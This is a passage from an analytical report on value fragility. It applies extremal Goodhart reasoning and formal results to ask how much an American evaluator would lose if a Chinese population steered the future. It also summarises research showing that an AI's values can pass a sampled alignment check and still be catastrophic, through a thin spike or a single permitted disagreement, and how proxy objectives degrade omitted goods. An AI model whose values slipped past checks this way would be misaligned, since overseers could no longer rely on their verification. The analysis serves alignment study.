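The extremal Goodhart argument isn't specific to machines, so it could apply between people too. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to keep the argument from applying to them.

One of his examples is the disagreement between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. The two groups often think in similar ways and even belong to the same blogging communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

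Classical utilitarians might also disagree among themselves. Some philosophers use the word "hedonium" for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If utilitarians settled on slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure, each might regard the others' hedonium as worthless. This example is less convincing because it assumes that value falls steeply with small departures from the ideal. Someone who cares about how pleasure feels would presumably think a slightly less pleasant kind was almost as good.

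Egoists differ in a simpler way, because each wants good things for a different person. Carlsmith notes that weaker kinds of partiality, toward one's family or community, cause the same problem. This could matter a great deal for the United States and China. If everyone in both countries strongly agreed that their own nation should come first, the survey gap would be zero, but the two populations would want very different futures.

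Carlsmith thinks that many people would do far better than a paperclip-maximizing AI, both at not killing everyone and at making the future a nice place to live. He also thinks that one can question or complicate the argument's assumptions in many ways, and he is wary of judging people by what they would do with the power to rearrange galaxies. In his view, much of the danger comes from imagining anyone with that much power.

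A paperclip universe scores about 0 on the value scale, so futures worth 0.05 and 0.9 would both be far better. Carlsmith's view rules out the claim that everyone else's future is as bad as paperclips, but it doesn't show how much value would be lost.

### Grace's objection

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace raises an objection to value fragility that Carlsmith also mentions. She argues that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific kinds of small difference, since each example removes an entire value, such as novelty or consciousness, and leaves the rest untouched. She compares this to describing a human face and forgetting the nostrils. A person writing a list can easily make this mistake, but a system that learns from many faces tends to get everything slightly wrong instead, and its faces usually still look like faces.

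People learn their values from examples too, so the objection is at least as strong when applied to populations. Americans and Chinese people both value family, freedom, pleasure and knowledge. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to each, not in whether one group lacks a value that the other has.

One reply is that a learned concept can work well on typical cases and still fail at the extremes. For example, an image-recognition network may reliably recognize cats in ordinary photographs, but when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates the part of the network that responds to cats, they often get noise and meaningless patterns instead of a cat. A population's idea of a good life might fail in the same way.

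Another reply is that giving a value less weight can have the same effect as leaving it out. Suppose one population cares slightly more about pleasure than knowledge, and another cares slightly more about knowledge. If each always gains more by spending the next unit of resources on its favorite, the first will create only pleasure and the second only knowledge. But if each additional unit of a good matters less than the one before, both populations will create plenty of pleasure and knowledge.

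It is also unclear what counts as a small difference. Two descriptions of happiness that look nearly identical to a person might be far apart in the terms an AI uses, and two that look very different might be close. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to give an AI human values, but much less of one when comparing two human populations, which probably use similar concepts. The reply therefore supports value fragility more strongly for AI than for the population differences this report covers.

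A more general response is to treat fragility as a matter of degree. How much a change in values affects the future depends on which values change and how they shape that future. If a single all-powerful optimizer did not value consciousness, the result could be ruinous. Giving slightly more or less weight to family duty might hardly matter in a society that can still correct its mistakes. On this view, "Is value fragile?" has no single answer, and someone who fears a China-steered future has to say which difference in values they have in mind and how it would make the future worse.

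Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer Grace point by point. They contend that existing work already addresses her objections, or that a slight change to the argument removes them. One of their main claims is that current techniques for aligning AI are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. This could be true even if value were not very fragile, because an AI's values might end up very far from human ones. The claim is therefore weak evidence about how Americans and Chinese would judge each other's futures.

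### Would anyone optimize that hard?

The argument assumes that someone will search a huge range of possible futures for the best one. Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky and those who share his outlook generally expect some form of extreme optimization unless civilization collapses or people coordinate very actively to avoid it.

In a passage included in AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values*, Grace gives one reason to expect an optimized future. Anyone who wants the world to go a certain way has a reason to control whatever might affect it, and for many goals that soon means nearly everything. It can also seem odd to choose a less optimized future, since it would be worse by the values of the population steering it.

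But real populations may not optimize like this. Optimizing for a set of values requires a consistent ranking of outcomes, and most people's values are vague and sometimes contradictory. Some of these values aren't about outcomes. For example, someone who thinks they must keep their promises doesn't usually want to maximize the number of kept promises in the universe.

Some people's wants are also limited. A population that could get 99 percent of what it wanted from a single solar system would have little reason to search the rest of the galaxy for the last 1 percent. Carlsmith raises this possibility, but he points out that if limited wants make people safe, they might make AIs safe too.

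A population might also deliberately stay close to what it knows. If people realize that their moral ideas are unreliable in very unfamiliar situations, they can change the world gradually and stop when they dislike the results. This also protects the other population, because the two sets of values are most alike in familiar situations. But it works only while people can still change course, so it offers no protection after an early lock-in.

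Such restraint in optimizing matters more when comparing two human populations than when comparing humans with an AI that wants paperclips. Even a weak attempt to maximize paperclips leaves little room for anything that people value, because the two goals have almost nothing in common. When two sets of values are similar, a moderate search will mostly find futures that both populations like. Only a very wide search will find one that is wonderful by one set of values and worthless by the other.

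One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that similar reasoning would make ordinary population growth bad for everyone already alive, since each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet few people think they would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The objection shows that differences in values do little harm while nobody has enough power to optimize very hard, but this might not remain true if someone did.

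### Compatriots and foreigners

If tiny differences in values are enough to ruin an optimized future, an American should fear a future steered by other Americans almost as much as one steered by Chinese people. At *d* = 0.5, a typical American's squared distance is 1 from the American average and 1.25 from the Chinese average (see the previous section). Under this argument, that person has a strong reason to prefer their own country only if the squared distance at which the future is ruined lies between 1 and 1.25.

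When both futures are ruined, *D*, the difference between their scores, is small. Suppose an American scores a US-steered future at 0.002 and a China-steered future at 0.001. Because they would lose so little through extinction, they should prefer the US-steered future even if it came with an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. Accepting that risk makes the choice of country sound very important, but raising the chance of the best feasible future by one percentage point would be worth about ten times as much to them as having the United States steer instead of China.

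The choice of country could still matter in two ways. First, one population might lack an essential value that the other has. If nearly all Americans cared about the experiences of digital minds, for example, and hardly any Chinese people did, the difference would resemble Yudkowsky's examples, and an average over many questions could hide it. No survey discussed so far has found a difference of this kind, and people within each country probably disagree widely about digital minds.

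The second concerns futures that are worse than extinction. Extremal Goodhart predicts a score near 0, because a random arrangement of matter contains neither joy nor suffering. But a population that wants some people to suffer could create a future that scores well below 0. If everything else in both futures were worth almost nothing to the evaluator, even a small difference in deliberate torment could decide which future was better. The evaluator would then learn more from the survey on eternal punishment, despite its weaknesses, than from any survey of what people hope for.

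## What formal models say about the loss from slightly different values

A small difference in values between two populations does little harm if both give nearly the same score to every possible future. If they agree on almost every future but not all of them, either population could lose everything when the other optimizes the future for its own values.

### When scores are close everywhere

Let *f* be the evaluator's scores for possible futures and *g* the steering population's scores. Suppose that the two scores never differ by more than ε on any future. Call the future with the highest *f* score *F* and the one with the highest *g* score *G*, so that the steering population chooses *G*. Then:

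1. *f*(*G*) ≥ *g*(*G*) − ε, because the two scores for *G* differ by at most ε.
2. *g*(*G*) ≥ *g*(*F*), because *G* is the steering population's favorite.
3. *g*(*F*) ≥ *f*(*F*) − ε, because the two scores for *F* differ by at most ε.

Together these give *f*(*G*) ≥ *f*(*F*) − 2ε, so the evaluator loses at most 2ε, however hard the population optimizes. If ε is 0.05 on the value scale, an American whose ideal future scores 1 would score the China-steered future at 0.9 or higher.

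The quantity ε is a difference in how good a future is, not the difference in values that surveys measure. No formula converts one into the other, and a small survey difference could accompany a large ε.

Real populations make a long series of decisions instead of choosing a whole future at once. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves a version of the bound for this case. The agent in the model receives a score between 0 and 1 at each time step, and each step of delay multiplies a score's weight by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. If the agent's scores are never more than ε away from the correct ones, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and no smaller bound holds in general. This bound grows as γ approaches 1, but so does the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is always at most a share 2ε of that total.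 With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

Slightly wrong values do not make this agent do worse and worse over time, even if it can rewrite itself, because it keeps choosing what is best by those values. But Tětek and colleagues show that an agent that sometimes chooses badly can rewrite itself into a worse and worse decision-maker, with losses that grow exponentially in the worst case. The 2ε bound therefore offers little reassurance if a population might later revise its values carelessly.

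The two directions of error also matter differently. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general bound for anyone who maximizes *g* when *f* is what counts:

loss ≤ min over *x* of {[*f*(*F*) − *f*(*x*)] + [*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)]} + max over *x* of [*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)].

The minimum is small if the steering population recognizes the worth of at least one very good future, but the maximum is small only if that population does not greatly overrate any future. If it never underrates or overrates a future by more than ε, the 2ε bound follows. An American therefore has little to fear from a Chinese population that is indifferent to many futures Americans would love, as long as it appreciates one of them. But if the Chinese population ranks even one terrible future above all others, the result would be disastrous.

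### When scores agree almost everywhere

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study weaker kinds of similarity in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who check that an AI's values *g* resemble human values *f* before letting it optimize the world, but the mathematics applies equally well to two populations. They call *g* catastrophic for *f* if ever stronger optimization for *g*, by any method, drives the expected value of *f* down to its minimum, and η-catastrophic if it drives that expected value to η or lower.

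Their simplest model has a finite number of possible worlds, *N*, each with a score between 0 and 1. The check allows *f* and *g* to differ on at most a share β of these worlds. Suppose that *f* gives no world a perfect score of 1 and does not give every world the same score. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic *g* can then pass the check if and only if

β ≥ 1/*N*.

One permitted disagreement is enough to make *g* catastrophic. For example, *g* could equal *f* for every world except the worst, which has a score of 1 under *g*.

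They illustrate this with an AI that controls two railway switches. People give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. An AI could agree with the first three scores and give the crash a 1. Twenty switches have more than a million configurations, so a check that allowed disagreement on even one in a million would not be strict enough.

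An evaluator who considers many worlds perfect is safer. If *f* takes at least three different values and gives *m* worlds a perfect score, the condition becomes

β ≥ (*m* + 1)/*N*,

because a catastrophic *g* must now lower the score of every perfect world as well as raise that of the worst one. Someone who regards a tenth of all worlds as perfect cannot suffer a total catastrophe from values that differ on no more than a tenth of them. This protection is incomplete, though. The worst world could still tie for first place, in which case the result would depend on how the optimizer broke the tie.

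#### The thin spike

In the continuous model, a world is a point in an *n*-dimensional box, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a limited space. Both *f* and *g* vary smoothly enough to have no sudden jumps, and each reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. The researchers draw worlds at random from some continuous distribution and require that the two scores rarely differ by much:

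Pr(|*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| > α) < β.

Cross and colleagues prove that for every *f*, some catastrophic *g* meets this requirement, however strictly α and β are set between 0 and 1.

The proof constructs such a *g* from *f* by lowering the highest scores very slightly and adding a spike that rises to 1 at a world where *f* is 0. The evaluator's worst world thus becomes the steering population's favorite. A second spike elsewhere takes *g* down to 0, because *g* must reach both ends of the scale. The spikes can be as thin as necessary, so random sampling will almost never reveal them. At the tip of the upward spike, the two scores differ by 1, so the smallest ε that covers every world is also 1 and the 2ε bound guarantees nothing.

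Like the one-in-a-million strange worlds in the previous section's example, the spike matters only to a population that searches widely enough to find it.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that such values exist, not that they are likely. They describe the spiked function as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural values that pass a strict check to be well aligned with human ones. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would need a probability distribution over the values that might arise, which their model does not include.

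This caveat is especially important for human populations. For a spike to separate Americans from Chinese people, the two groups would have to agree about nearly everything while one saw the other's worst possible outcome as the best. The surveys contain no evidence of such a pattern.

In a milder version that is easier to imagine, a population that favors eternal punishment thinks only that adding a small hell would improve an already excellent world, not that a world of torment is better than every other. The hell would take few resources, so a thorough search for that population's best world would find one that includes it. An evaluator who thinks a little torment outweighs a great deal of happiness would regard that world as terrible, even if they agreed with the population about everything else in it.

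### When one population leaves out a good

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), published several years before the work on spikes, analyzes a more ordinary kind of difference, in which people give a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world they care about. In the model, people always prefer more of each attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs among them.

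If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. That would improve the robot's objective, so the state would not have been final.

Their example is a website's recommendation system. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system optimizes only two of these. At first the designers benefit, because some resources are still unused. Later the gains shrink, and losses in the other two attributes exceed them. Resources are limited so that the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100. Serving all four equally would give each a value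 of 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, serving only two equally gives each about 7.1, for a total of about 14.1, or 71 percent of the best possible total.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when omitting attributes from an objective can do unlimited harm. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set, which roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall forever without the state becoming infeasible or worse than that level. When this holds, optimizing the incomplete objective will push utility below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

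In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attribute may have a floor that prevents serious harm, and too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimization can go wrong even with such a limit.

Neth illustrates the importance of the floor with a world that contains happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can be negative. The world's value is *x* + *y*, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who cared only about happiness would choose about 4.25 of it and no beauty. To someone who cares about both, that world has 64 percent of the maximum value. It would be better than the present if the world now has 2 of each, but worse if it now has 3 of each.

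Neth distinguishes the ideal loss, which compares the outcome with the best feasible world, from the actual loss, which compares it with the world at the start. For an American evaluator who would get their ideal future if Americans steered, the difference *D* between the American-steered and China-steered futures is the ideal loss. A China-steered future could therefore be much better than today's world and still involve a large *D*.

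Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if today's world contains some of an omitted good and every feasible world with the minimum amount of that good would be worse than today's. Under this condition, an optimizer that ignores the good will eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition seems plausible for goods such as consciousness or freedom from agony, but much less plausible for a national style of cooking.

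### When both populations want the same goods

Americans and Chinese people mostly seem to value the same things to different degrees. Neth notes that an objective can include every good and still give some the wrong weight. The model of omitted attributes does not cover this case, but Cross and colleagues' third model does.

Both *f* and *g* now depend on the same attributes, and both always rise when any attribute rises. The important set is the frontier, which consists of the attainable combinations in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If the attainable combinations are bounded, Cross and colleagues prove that an η-catastrophic *g* exists if and only if

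*f*(*s*) ≤ η for some point *s* on the frontier.

Agreement about which things are good therefore guarantees only that the outcome is on the frontier. For example, a restaurant's AI that cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are could still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. However, the outcome could be the worst attainable one only if the evaluator's worst attainable point were on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but unnatural.

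#### A worked example with two goods

Suppose the two goods are personal freedom, *a*, and social order, *b*. Neither can be negative, and a world with neither scores 0. The evaluator values a world at *f* = 2*a* + *b*, and the steering population values it at *g* = *a* + 2*b*. How much the evaluator loses depends on the trade-off between freedom and order.

- **A curved frontier,** *a*² + *b*² = 1. Giving up a little of one good at first yields a lot of the other. The steering population chooses *a* = 1/√5 and *b* = 2/√5, which the evaluator scores at 4/√5. The evaluator's own choice would have scored √5, so they keep 80 percent of the maximum.
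- **A straight frontier,** *a* + *b* = 1. Each unit of one good costs a unit of the other. The steering population chooses order alone, which the evaluator scores at 1 out of a possible 2. They keep 50 percent.
- **No competition,** with each good able to reach 1 whatever happens to the other. Both parties choose the maximum of both goods, and the evaluator keeps 100 percent.

Other frontiers could be worse for the evaluator, but the evaluator would keep at least 25 percent of *f*(*F*) on any of them. With these weights, *f* is always between half of *g* and twice *g*, so *f*(*G*) ≥ ½*g*(*G*) ≥ ½*g*(*F*) ≥ ¼*f*(*F*). The evaluator's share comes close to this minimum if the resources that produce one unit of order could instead have produced almost two units of freedom.

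The table repeats the calculation for weights that are closer together. In each case the evaluator gives the larger weight to freedom and the steering population gives it to order.

| How the goods compete | Share kept with weights 2 and 1 | Share kept with weights 1.1 and 1 | Share kept with weights 1.01 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved frontier | 80% | 99.5% | more than 99.9% |
| Straight frontier | 50% | 91% | 99% |
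| No competition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Any frontier, at least | 25% | 83% | 98% |

Populations that weight two goods almost equally lose little by getting each other's worlds, even when those worlds are completely different. On the straight frontier with weights of 1.01 and 1, one population creates only freedom and the other creates only order, yet each would give the other's world 99 percent of the score of its own. A slightly lower weight can lead a population to create none of a good, as if it didn't value that good at all, but the loss is still small because it barely prefers the other good.

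This reassurance depends on how the evaluator combines the goods. If the evaluator multiplies them instead of adding them, a world without freedom is worth nothing, however orderly it is. The minimum shares in the last row also hold only if both parties count each good as positive. If one population wants wrongdoers to suffer and the other finds their suffering terrible, there is no such minimum.

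### How much two sets of values must share

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable AI will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues any fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In the paper's model, an AI that acts at random is harmless. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective may rearrange the whole world.

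They calculate how much information an objective must contain about people's true values before it is safe to maximize. Let *V* be the lowest acceptable expected score, and let *u* be a number slightly above the average score that results from maximizing an objective unrelated to those values. (Precisely, *u* is that average plus half a standard deviation.) Let *p* be the highest chance that any one particular outcome will turn out to be achievable. Then

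information in bits ≥ (1/*p*) × KL(*V*, *u*),

where KL(*V*, *u*) = *V* log₂(*V*/*u*) + (1 − *V*) log₂[(1 − *V*)/(1 − *u*)] measures how far apart the two scores are when one treats them as probabilities. If *V* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.001, this term is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. The factor 1/*p* appears because nobody knows in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to identify good alternatives for a huge number of situations.

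By this standard, a survey contains almost no information. Twelve answers on an 11-point scale contain at most 42 bits. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and they still expect the amount of information required to be prohibitive for a realistic AI.

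Human values are far from independent in this sense. If Chinese people abhor one form of torture, an American can be fairly sure that they abhor a slightly different form. The two populations also have similar bodies, needs and emotions, so each one's values probably tell us a lot about the other's. The theorem therefore gives us good reason to doubt that a short questionnaire could establish that two populations' values are close enough, but little reason to think that they aren't.

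Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. They penalize the AI for departing from a harmless default, and vary how much its objective counts relative to the penalty. However tight the limit on how much information the objective may contain, some objective within that limit, optimized to some limited degree, will do better on average than the default, provided only that the available defaults sometimes differ in value. Two populations with quite different values could likewise benefit from each other's moderate improvements to the world, even if each would dislike the other's ideal.

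### When people want something as a means

All these results take people's values as given, but a survey may not reveal them. Someone who calls social order very important may value it for its own sake, or may value it because they think it keeps their family safe, and might lose interest in it if something else did that better. Similarly, people may want freedom for its own sake or because free societies tend to be rich.

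Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much harm this confusion can do, using a world with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which is worth 0. From there it can occasionally reach an intermediate state, which is worth −1 for every step spent in it. The intermediate state leads to the goal, which is worth a large amount *M*, and the agent then returns to the common state.

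Suppose *M* is 100 and the average wait is 1,000 steps. The best plan is to pass through the intermediate state each time, which earns about 0.1 per step. Now suppose the agent mistakes the intermediate state for something good in itself and gives it a value of 5, a twentieth of the value of the goal. It calculates that staying there forever would earn 5 per step, compared with about 0.1 for continuing to the goal. It therefore stays, and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

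Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen however slight the confusion is. They define the agent's mistaken reward as a mixture of a state's true reward and its usefulness for getting later rewards:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × usefulness,

apart from changes of scale that do not affect choices. For any fixed β above 0, if *M* is large enough and the wait long enough, the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state.

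The confusion does so much harm in this example because the agent cannot reach the valuable state often and can stay as long as it likes in a useful but unpleasant state. The theorem covers only this example, and the researchers say that their definition of confusion is probably too restrictive for real settings. The result therefore shows that mistaking means for ends can be disastrous, but not how often it would be.

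The mistake is easy to make because people's choices reflect both what they enjoy and what they expect to follow. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of inferring rewards from choices can confuse the two completely. If people choose between single steps with the future in mind, the method learns how useful each state is and treats that as its reward.

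For comparisons between countries, this confusion can make a survey gap misleading in either direction. Suppose Chinese respondents rate order more highly than Americans do only because they expect disorder to be more damaging. A technology that prevented the damage would remove the disagreement, and the gap would have no bearing on the far future. Conversely, two populations could give identical answers about order even if one values it for its own sake and the other only for its benefits. They would cooperate until technology separated order from those benefits, after which they would want different futures.

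A population could also make this mistake about its own values. If it locked in institutions that maximized order because order had always been useful, it might create a future that its members would reject on reflection. An American who disliked that future would not deeply disagree with Chinese values, since people in China would have reason to dislike it too.

### What a survey would have to cover

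The 2ε bound requires agreement on every outcome the steering population might choose, but surveys mostly cover ordinary life. The faster disagreement can grow as outcomes become less familiar, the less we can infer about those outcomes from agreement on ordinary questions.

Suppose that two populations' scores differ by at most α on every situation in a survey, and that the difference grows by at most *K* for each unit of distance from the nearest such situation. At a distance *r*, the scores differ by at most α + *Kr*. If the steering population never goes further than that, the evaluator loses at most

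2(α + *Kr*).

With α = 0.05 and *K* = 0.1, the maximum loss is 0.3 at one unit of distance and 0.9 at four. This limit rules out thin spikes near familiar life, because a spike requires disagreement to grow very quickly with distance. But nobody has measured *K* for human values, or knows how far a technologically advanced future lies from anything in a questionnaire.

Surveying more people about the same situations would not help, because it would make α more precise but leave *K* and *r* unchanged. Buckman and colleagues found the same problem in algorithms that learn from a fixed set of past experience. If an algorithm takes its data at face value, guaranteeing good performance may require data that reveal the value of every available policy. The algorithm can do badly even with almost unlimited data about an excellent policy, because it may overrate another policy for which it has little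 data. They argue that most real problems are like this, since bad options vastly outnumber good ones and nobody can collect enough data to judge them all.

Their remedy is to be pessimistic and choose the option that would do best if the world were as bad as the evidence allows. Such a chooser mostly avoids options it knows little about, though it might miss some much better ones. The cautious population in the previous section behaves similarly when it stays close to familiar life.

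Without that kind of restraint, answers about extreme outcomes matter most. The Global Preference Survey's questions stayed close to everyday experience, and only the questions about eternal punishment went far beyond it.

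## How the evaluator's own values change the size of the loss

In the examples with freedom and order, a population that produced plenty of one good could partly make up for a shortage of the other. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that on most plausible moral views, a future can be rich, free and happy and still lose most of its possible value through a single mistake, which its inhabitants may never notice. How much an evaluator loses when another population shapes the future therefore depends on how much value a mistake removes under the evaluator's own moral view.

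### Single flaws

Many moral views see a catastrophe in the present world, but they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying from easily preventable diseases. People who care about animals see tens of billions of them living in misery on farms. Greater wealth might solve some of these problems, so Moorhouse and MacAskill look for mistakes that could persist even if everyone were rich and got most of what they wanted for themselves.

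One such mistake concerns the number of people. If a civilization chooses to stay in one solar system, someone who thinks that value grows with the number of good lives will say that a flourishing galaxy could have been billions of times better. But filling the galaxy could also be a mistake. The total view in population ethics adds up everyone's wellbeing, so on this view the best future might contain an enormous population whose members are each only moderately well off. On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so the same population might be worth very little.

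Digital minds pose a similar problem. If people own them as they now own software, these minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If people instead give them full rights, including the vote, they could multiply faster than biological humans and soon outvote them. An evaluator who thinks human values are especially important would consider that a disaster, but one who doesn't might not.

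The earlier example of endless bliss without knowledge or friendship also works in reverse. Someone who thinks only feelings matter would think a universe of friendship, striving and discovery wasted resources that could have supported more bliss.

A small difference in discount rates can greatly change how much a population values the long-run future. Suppose that in 2100 two populations agree about what makes a year good, but one of them gives each successive year 2 percent less weight than the year before. A project would improve the next year by one unit and make every year from 2300 onward, for a million years, worse by half a unit. The population that discounts counts the later losses as about 0.44 units in total, so it approves the project. The other population counts them as about 500,000 units. (Moorhouse and MacAskill use a similar example in which the losses begin in 2250, which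 is slightly too early because the discounted losses would be about 1.2 units and outweigh the gain.) A gap in patience of this kind would matter enormously, but the Global Preference Survey measured only how people treat their own rewards.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list about a dozen issues like these, including how to divide up the resources of space and whether a future of identical, perfectly happy lives would be missing something. They stress that often no safe option is acceptable to every reasonable view. But no single evaluator holds all the views that turn these possibilities into flaws. Someone who cares only about feelings, for example, sees no loss if blissful beings lack knowledge or friendship. A future can therefore fail by one person's standards in fewer ways than the list suggests.

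### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill model this sensitivity to single flaws by multiplying. A future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of *N* factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and its value is the product of the scores:

*v* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ, where *n* = *N*.

One low score makes the product low, even if the other scores are high. In their example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021. They compare this to someone whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression.

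If the scores are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected average is 0.5 however many there are. Their expected product is 2⁻ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as *N* grows. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, three-quarters of futures have a product below 0.034, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. On the value scale, 1 is the 99.99th percentile, which in this model is a product of about 0.64. Only about 0.6 percent of futures are worth more than half as much as the best feasible one on that scale.

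Some moral views have this multiplicative form. Total utilitarianism, for instance, multiplies the number of beings by their average wellbeing, so a vast future full of beings that feel nothing has no value. But the model does not apply to evaluators who let plenty of one good make up for a lack of another, because they do not multiply the goods.

The model also cannot represent futures worse than extinction, because a product of numbers between 0 and 1 never falls below 0. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or unimportant. The omission matters here because one of the best-studied differences between the two populations concerns eternal punishment. Allowing negative scores would not fix the model, because the product of two negative factors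 is positive.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since a society that reasons well would probably do well on many factors at once. In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the argument, Moorhouse (posting as finm) points out that correlation between the factors can greatly raise the expected value of the future without raising the expected score on any of them. For example, if all five scores were always equal, the expected product would be 1/6, about five times as high as with independent scores. With 100 factors, it would be about 0.01 instead of roughly 10⁻³⁰.

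### Which moral views are fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument, which does not rely on multiplying, classifies moral views by how the greatest achievable value grows with the resources available. A view is fussy if, by its standards, a future worth more than half as much as the best feasible one is very unlikely (say, less than a 1 percent chance) when nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. The condition about effort matters because a population that deliberately aimed at what a fussy view values could still achieve a future that the view rates highly.

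Unbounded views set no limit on how valuable a future can be. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, the most plausible are linear, which means that doubling the resources roughly doubles the achievable value. Linear views are fussy partly because of scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best future. On these views, value also depends heavily on how a population uses its resources, because the best use of a given amount of matter is probably far better than almost any other.

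The evidence for this last claim is thin. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet. They add that uncertainty also supports the claim, because someone who gives real weight to the possibility that a few uses are vastly better than the rest should account for it when estimating how good a typical use is by comparison.

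Linear views imply that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed solar system of happy, free people. Many people find this fanatical and would prefer a view with an upper limit on value. But if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it makes almost no difference in practice. The universe is probably enormous and probably contains many other civilizations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curved value function is almost straight, so these views behave like linear ones, and just as few futures count as near-best.

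An easygoing view must instead limit the value of the difference humanity makes, and set the limit low enough for humanity to get close to it. Even then, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose *g* flourishing star systems are worth 1 − 2⁻ᵍ, so one is worth half the limit of 1, and the same number of miserable ones are worth the negative of that. A view that aggregates separately applies this formula to the good and the bad, then adds the results. A view that aggregates jointly subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula.

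Suppose population A would create ten flourishing star systems and one as miserable as each of the others is good, while population B would create five flourishing ones and no miserable ones. The table shows how different evaluators would score the two futures, assuming the best feasible future fills all of the roughly 10²² reachable stars.

| Evaluator's view | A's future | B's future | A's score minus B's |
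|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, or with a limit on the value of the whole universe | at most 9 × 10⁻²² | at most 5 × 10⁻²² | at most 4 × 10⁻²² |
| Limit on humanity's difference, joint aggregation | 0.998 | 0.969 | 0.03 |
| Limit on humanity's difference, separate aggregation | 0.499 | 0.969 | −0.47 |

The evaluators disagree about which future is better and by how much. On a linear view, A's future is almost twice as good as B's, but both are nearly worthless compared with what was possible.

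Separate aggregation makes a view fussy about suffering. If every star within reach had a flourishing civilization except one, which had a miserable civilization, the good would reach the limit but the single miserable system would subtract 0.5, so the future would be worth no more than half as much as the best feasible one. For scale, one part in 10²² of the world's wealth today, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, is about four-millionths of a cent.

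For an evaluator like this, *D* depends heavily on whether there is also a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose supporters of eternal punishment control more than a tiny share of the future in both countries. With a lower limit, the suffering in both futures would reach it, and *D* would be close to zero. Without one, each additional miserable star system might count as much as the last. A one-percentage-point difference in the share of resources devoted to torment would amount to 10²⁰ star systems, and *D* would be enormous.

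#### The case for easygoing views

Joint aggregation does produce an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it has implausible consequences. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and just enough flourishing ones to cancel them out. It scores 0, the same as extinction. Adding one flourishing star system would barely change this future but would raise its score to 0.5. If value has no lower limit, the view may also favor human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a much larger chance of a near-best one. And any view that counts only the difference humanity makes can prefer one option to another even when the other's prospects for the universe as a whole are no worse.

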